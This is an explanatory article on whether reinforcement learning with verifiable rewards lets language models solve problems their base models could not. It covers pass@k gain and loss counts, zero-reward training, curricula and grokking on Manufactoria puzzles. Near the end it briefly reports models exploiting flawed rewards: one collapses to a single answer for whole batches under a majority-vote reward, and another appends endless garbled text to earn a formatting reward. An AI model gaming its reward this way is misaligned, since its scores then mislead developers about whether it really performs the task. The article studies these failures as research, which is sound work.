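The hardest step still limits what selecting in stages can reach. If a necessary idea has a probability of one in a billion after every prompt the search can construct, more rounds won't help. The search then needs a different prior, which could come, for example, from training the model on its own successes.

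## When selection also trains the model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on its own successes. It draws samples and scores them, as best-of-n does, but then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the successful ones more probable. The next samples come from the adjusted model. When a program can check the answers, for example against a known result or with software tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They disagree about whether such training reaches solutions that selection over the base model would miss, or only makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach.

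### How a reward changes the model

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a simple version of a common method. Each training step works as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in 16 is correct, it ends up with 15/16, or about +0.94, and each wrong answer with −1/16, or about −0.06.
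4. The program changes the parameters slightly, raising the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowering the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers.

The method gives every token in a correct answer the same credit, including tokens that belong to a detour or a mistake.

The reweighting formula for a fixed prior changes the answer probabilities for one question without changing those for any other. A network can't do this exactly because it computes every probability with the same parameters, so making one answer more likely also affects the answers to other questions.

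Prakash and Buvanesh tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on star-shaped networks of points with ten branches of ten points each. The model saw each network only as a list of connections and had to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. It earned no reward on these puzzles. After training only on smaller stars, with five branches of five points, it solved about 65% of the large ones. Exact reweighting on the small puzzles would have left its chances on the large ones unchanged.

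Shared parameters can also make a model worse. Wu and colleagues prove that exact reweighting never lowers expected pass@k, for any k. So if a trained model can no longer solve questions that its base model could, the cause must be some way that actual training differs from exact reweighting, such as its shared parameters or limited number of samples.

Many systems also use a KL penalty to hold the model near a reference copy, but the copy doesn't have to stay fixed. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in the first stage of training, and dropped the penalty in the next stage. When the reference moves with the model, a small penalty at each step doesn't keep the model close to where it started. Suppose a prior gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.1, and each round of exact reweighting multiplies its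 odds by 9 (β = ln 9). The probability goes to 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.99. If the reference is updated after every round, the three penalties are 0.51, 0.37 and 0.07 nats, but the final distribution is 2.2 nats from the original prior.

Repeated exact reweighting has the same effect as a single stronger round. Three rounds multiply an output's probability by exp(3βr), up to rescaling, so outputs with zero probability stay at zero and two equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. If training makes new solutions reachable, it does so because the network generalises from its rewards.

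### When no sample succeeds

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, each reward equals the average, so the rewards produce no update. The model learns only from questions it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

That makes the first success important. Suppose each sampled answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct on every training question, and each step samples 16 answers to each of 48 questions, 768 in total. The first success then takes about 1,300 steps on average, and it changes the parameters only slightly.

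Prakash and Buvanesh tested the plain method and three others on the large star puzzles, and none of the four solved a single one. The first of the other three gives credit to individual steps of an answer by restarting from each step and measuring how often the model then succeeds. The model never succeeded from any step, so every step got zero credit. The second measures the same thing with a stronger helper model. This produced a signal for about half of the steps, but the trained model degenerated into repeating characters or words. The third rewards the model for getting at least one answer right in several attempts. It penalized failures so heavily that the outputs also degenerated.

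Adding easier puzzles to the training set worked, without any change to the method.

| Training puzzles (branches × points per branch) | Result on the 10 × 10 puzzles |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 only | None solved |
| Half 10 × 10, half 2 × 5 | None solved |
| Half 10 × 10, half 5 × 2 | None solved |
| Half 10 × 10, half 5 × 5 | About 85% solved |
| Equal parts of all four | The model learned to solve them |

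The two failed mixtures taught the model habits that did not help on the large puzzles. After practice with two branches, it often explored two branches and gave up. After practice with branches of two points, it looked up one connection and never learned to backtrack. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the right practice gives the model larger units of behaviour, such as following a branch to its end and returning, so it no longer has to find the solution token by token.

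This result comes from one artificial task and one small model. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so the base model must have had trouble following ten connections without a mistake, or writing a usable answer at all. The task was therefore probably not hard because it required a rare idea.

### The evidence for a limit

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) made the opening claim. It compared models before and after training, giving each model different numbers of samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up or moved ahead with many. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's support ultimately bounds what the trained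 model can do.

The curves can cross like this if training improves the model on some questions and makes it worse on others. Suppose training raises the chance of success on one question from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. With one sample per question, the trained model does far better. With 5,000 samples per question, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only about a 5% chance of solving the second.

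Wu and colleagues looked for such exchanges question by question. The first version of their paper had the subtitle *Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin*, and Sun, Cao and colleagues took that version as a theoretical argument that this kind of training can't go beyond the base model. The revised subtitle has "May or May Not" instead, and the paper now relies mainly on counts of solved questions, where a question is solved if at least one sample passes the checker. The models in this table had 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most others.

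| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. The ProRL results are the most striking because ProRL's long training runs were supposed to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Four of ProRL's developers also worked on this study.

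Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model has a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each sample, it solves the question in only 63% of runs of 8,192 samples, so two runs of the same model would disagree about it almost half the time. But chance would produce gains and losses equally often. A split as uneven as ProRL's 48 to 175 would then almost never occur, while one at least as uneven as Phi-4's 16 to 23 would occur about a third of the time. So the ProRL losses are real, but the Phi-4 losses may be due to chance.

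The base models had also solved more questions than they had missed, so training could lose more questions than it could gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2's base model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. Training lost about 7% of those and gained about 6% of the other 841. The two rates are nearly equal, and some of the 841 were probably impossible to gain because they ask for facts the model never learned or have faulty reference answers.

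Lucky guesses may explain some of the losses. Over 32 attempts at a mathematics question, the base model's final answers were about as spread out as 3.7 equally likely options, while the trained ProRL model's were about as spread out as 1.9. A model that gives fewer different answers is less likely to hit the right one by accident in thousands of samples. But guessing can't explain all of the losses, because ProRL-1.5B-v1 also lost 37 programming questions and gained 16, and the checker for those questions runs the code.

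The clearest loss came on a task that requires computing powers of numbers in scientific notation, where a lucky guess is unlikely. The base model solved every question within 32 samples. ProRL solved 62% with one sample, compared with the base model's 47%, but stayed at 90% from eight samples to 1,024.

Even so, a limit on one training method need not be a limit of the base model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice on the same problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given solutions. With 256 samples per question on a set of olympiad problems, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 questions and lost 25, while reinforcement learning gained 25 and lost 61. With a single sample, reinforcement learning did as well or better on most of the tests. The same network could therefore produce a wider range of solutions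 than it did after reinforcement learning.

The losses also grew as training went on. When Wu and colleagues tracked another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps, its pass@256 on the olympiad problems fell from 88% to 80%. On two harder sets, the number of questions it solved rose at first, then fell below its starting value.

### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one cautiously (SimpleRL) and one more freely (DAPO). The team calculated what each model would have predicted at every token of answers that the trained versions had written.

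The base and trained models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 98% of tokens for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Where they clearly differed, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model.

A few changed token choices account for most of the improvement. In the experiment, the base model wrote answers, but the trained version chose the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 8% to 25%, the trained version's own score. With DAPO, replacing 280 tokens raised it from 8% to 44%. Swapping a small share of the trained versions' tokens back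 to the base model's choices removed the gains.

This fits the idea that training steers a model along paths it could already have taken. But "could have taken" covers a huge range of probabilities. If 38 tokens each have a probability of one in three, the chance of drawing all of them is about 10^−18. The real obstacle was much smaller, because other sequences lead to the same answers, as the base model's 8% shows. Still, a change that looks minor at each token can make a whole line of reasoning many orders of magnitude more likely, and counting unlikely tokens can't distinguish a large shift from a small one.

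### The evidence for expansion

Wu and colleagues also found tasks on which ProRL kept its lead over the base model. On boxnet, with 16,384 samples, ProRL solved 49% of the questions and the base model solved 35%. They suggest that training may have made the model better at combining steps that it could previously do only some of the time. It may also have taught the model to write answers in the form the checker accepts, since ProRL had trained on this collection of tasks. They adjusted the prompts and the checker to reduce this second effect, but can't rule it out.

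*Ring-Zero*, from July 2026, is the largest test described here. Tang and colleagues started with a trillion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it on mathematics problems without worked solutions from people. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that both sides of the dispute are right about different phases. In their account, the model first learns ways of reasoning that the base model hardly ever used, then learns to use them more reliably.

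The early rise is good evidence against the claim that training only sharpens, but what the model discovered is less clear. Models at this stage rarely write out their reasoning, and the training program raised the maximum answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens over time, so some of the gain may come from working through problems at length. The levelling off is also ambiguous, because pass@1024 stops rising once the model has solved every solvable question on a test.

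A comparison of model sizes suggests that the search can limit performance. On the 2024 mathematics examination, the trillion-parameter model scored 89% after 3,600 steps, while a model with 104 billion parameters reached only 72% after 5,200 steps of the same training. When Tang and colleagues trained the smaller model on solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, it scored 86%. The smaller model could therefore represent much better reasoning than its own trial and error had found.

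### Partial credit and a sudden jump

Sun, Cao and colleagues, some of whom also built the *OMEGA* tests, tried to train a model on a task it had never solved. They used Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions written in it, and described the language in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

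Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, as the zero-reward argument implies, so Sun, Cao and colleagues began training with partial credit.

1. For about 100 steps, a program's reward was the share of test tapes that it handled correctly. This reward rose and then stalled, with complete solutions still below 0.01% of samples.
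2. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%.
3. After that it climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

Researchers call such a long plateau followed by a sudden jump *grokking*. The model still had complete solutions to learn from during the plateau. At 768 programs per step, 450 steps produce about 350,000 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would supply about 350 complete solutions. Partial credit had moved the model from producing practically no complete solutions to producing them rarely. It plays the same role as a score for unfinished work in staged selection, but the progress accumulates in the model's parameters instead of its prompt.

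The recipe needs a useful partial score. In a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose modestly, but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on related puzzles can replace a useful partial score, but only some related puzzles work. Practice on a family about matching repeated patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, while practice on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not.

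Sun, Cao and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features, such as a rotating box or gravity, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems in some combinations of those features it hadn't trained on, whereas training in *OMEGA* had helped little with combining skills. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

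### Where the two sides differ

Part of the dispute is about when to call a solution absent from the prior. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Someone who draws 100 samples before and after training will say that the model discovered something, while someone who draws a million will say that it became more reliable at something it could already do, and each will be right for the number of samples they drew.

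These studies draw very different numbers of samples. Eight failures at a question are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and 128 failures with a rate of up to 2.3%. The Manufactoria result is stronger because the model failed all 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. There could still be solutions that a search with 30,000 samples would probably find. Wu and colleagues draw more samples, so they can detect much rarer successes, but they are also more likely to count lucky guesses.

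Errors in the checker do more harm in training than in selection, because a wrongly accepted answer spoils only one search in best-of-n, while reinforcement learning makes similar answers more likely on other questions too. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model without known answers, rewarding each answer that agreed with most of the model's other answers to the same question. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, until the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different questions. They largely prevented this by letting the reward change the reasoning but not the tokens of the final answer. In a milder case, Tang and colleagues rewarded correct formatting without requiring the answer to stop, and the model learned to append endless garbled text.

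The choice of base model also matters. The base models in the ProRL, AceReason and Skywork results had been trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They therefore probably already had some of the abilities that training can discover, which would leave less to gain. After training, a 1-billion-parameter model from another family, OLMo-2, solved 83 mathematics questions that its base model had not, but failed on 104 that its base model had solved. The new questions made up about 10% of its successes, compared with at most 2% for the models in the table. However, the OLMo-2 comparison used only 256 samples per question, so more of its gains may be questions that the base model would have solved with more samples.

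Most of the models are also small. The counts of gained and lost questions cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had the smallest net losses. The trillion-parameter result suggests expansion, but it comes from a single training run and does not show which questions the model lost.

Tang and colleagues argue that what a model learned in pretraining forms a "rigid upper bound", and that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts or proof techniques missing from the pretraining data. This is a judgement, because testing it would require a model pretrained on text with a concept removed. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as missing. The Manufactoria solutions were not in the training data, but they use ideas that are common in programming, such as stepping through a sequence and remembering what has appeared.

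None of these experiments compares a model with people. Examination questions have known answers, and a patient player could presumably solve the Manufactoria puzzles. A trained model may therefore solve problems its base model cannot and still be well within the human range, or it may exceed that range without solving anything beyond its base model's reach. To test whether training takes a system past both limits, researchers could repeat the count of gained and lost questions on open problems, using a proof checker and drawing equally many samples from the model before and after training.
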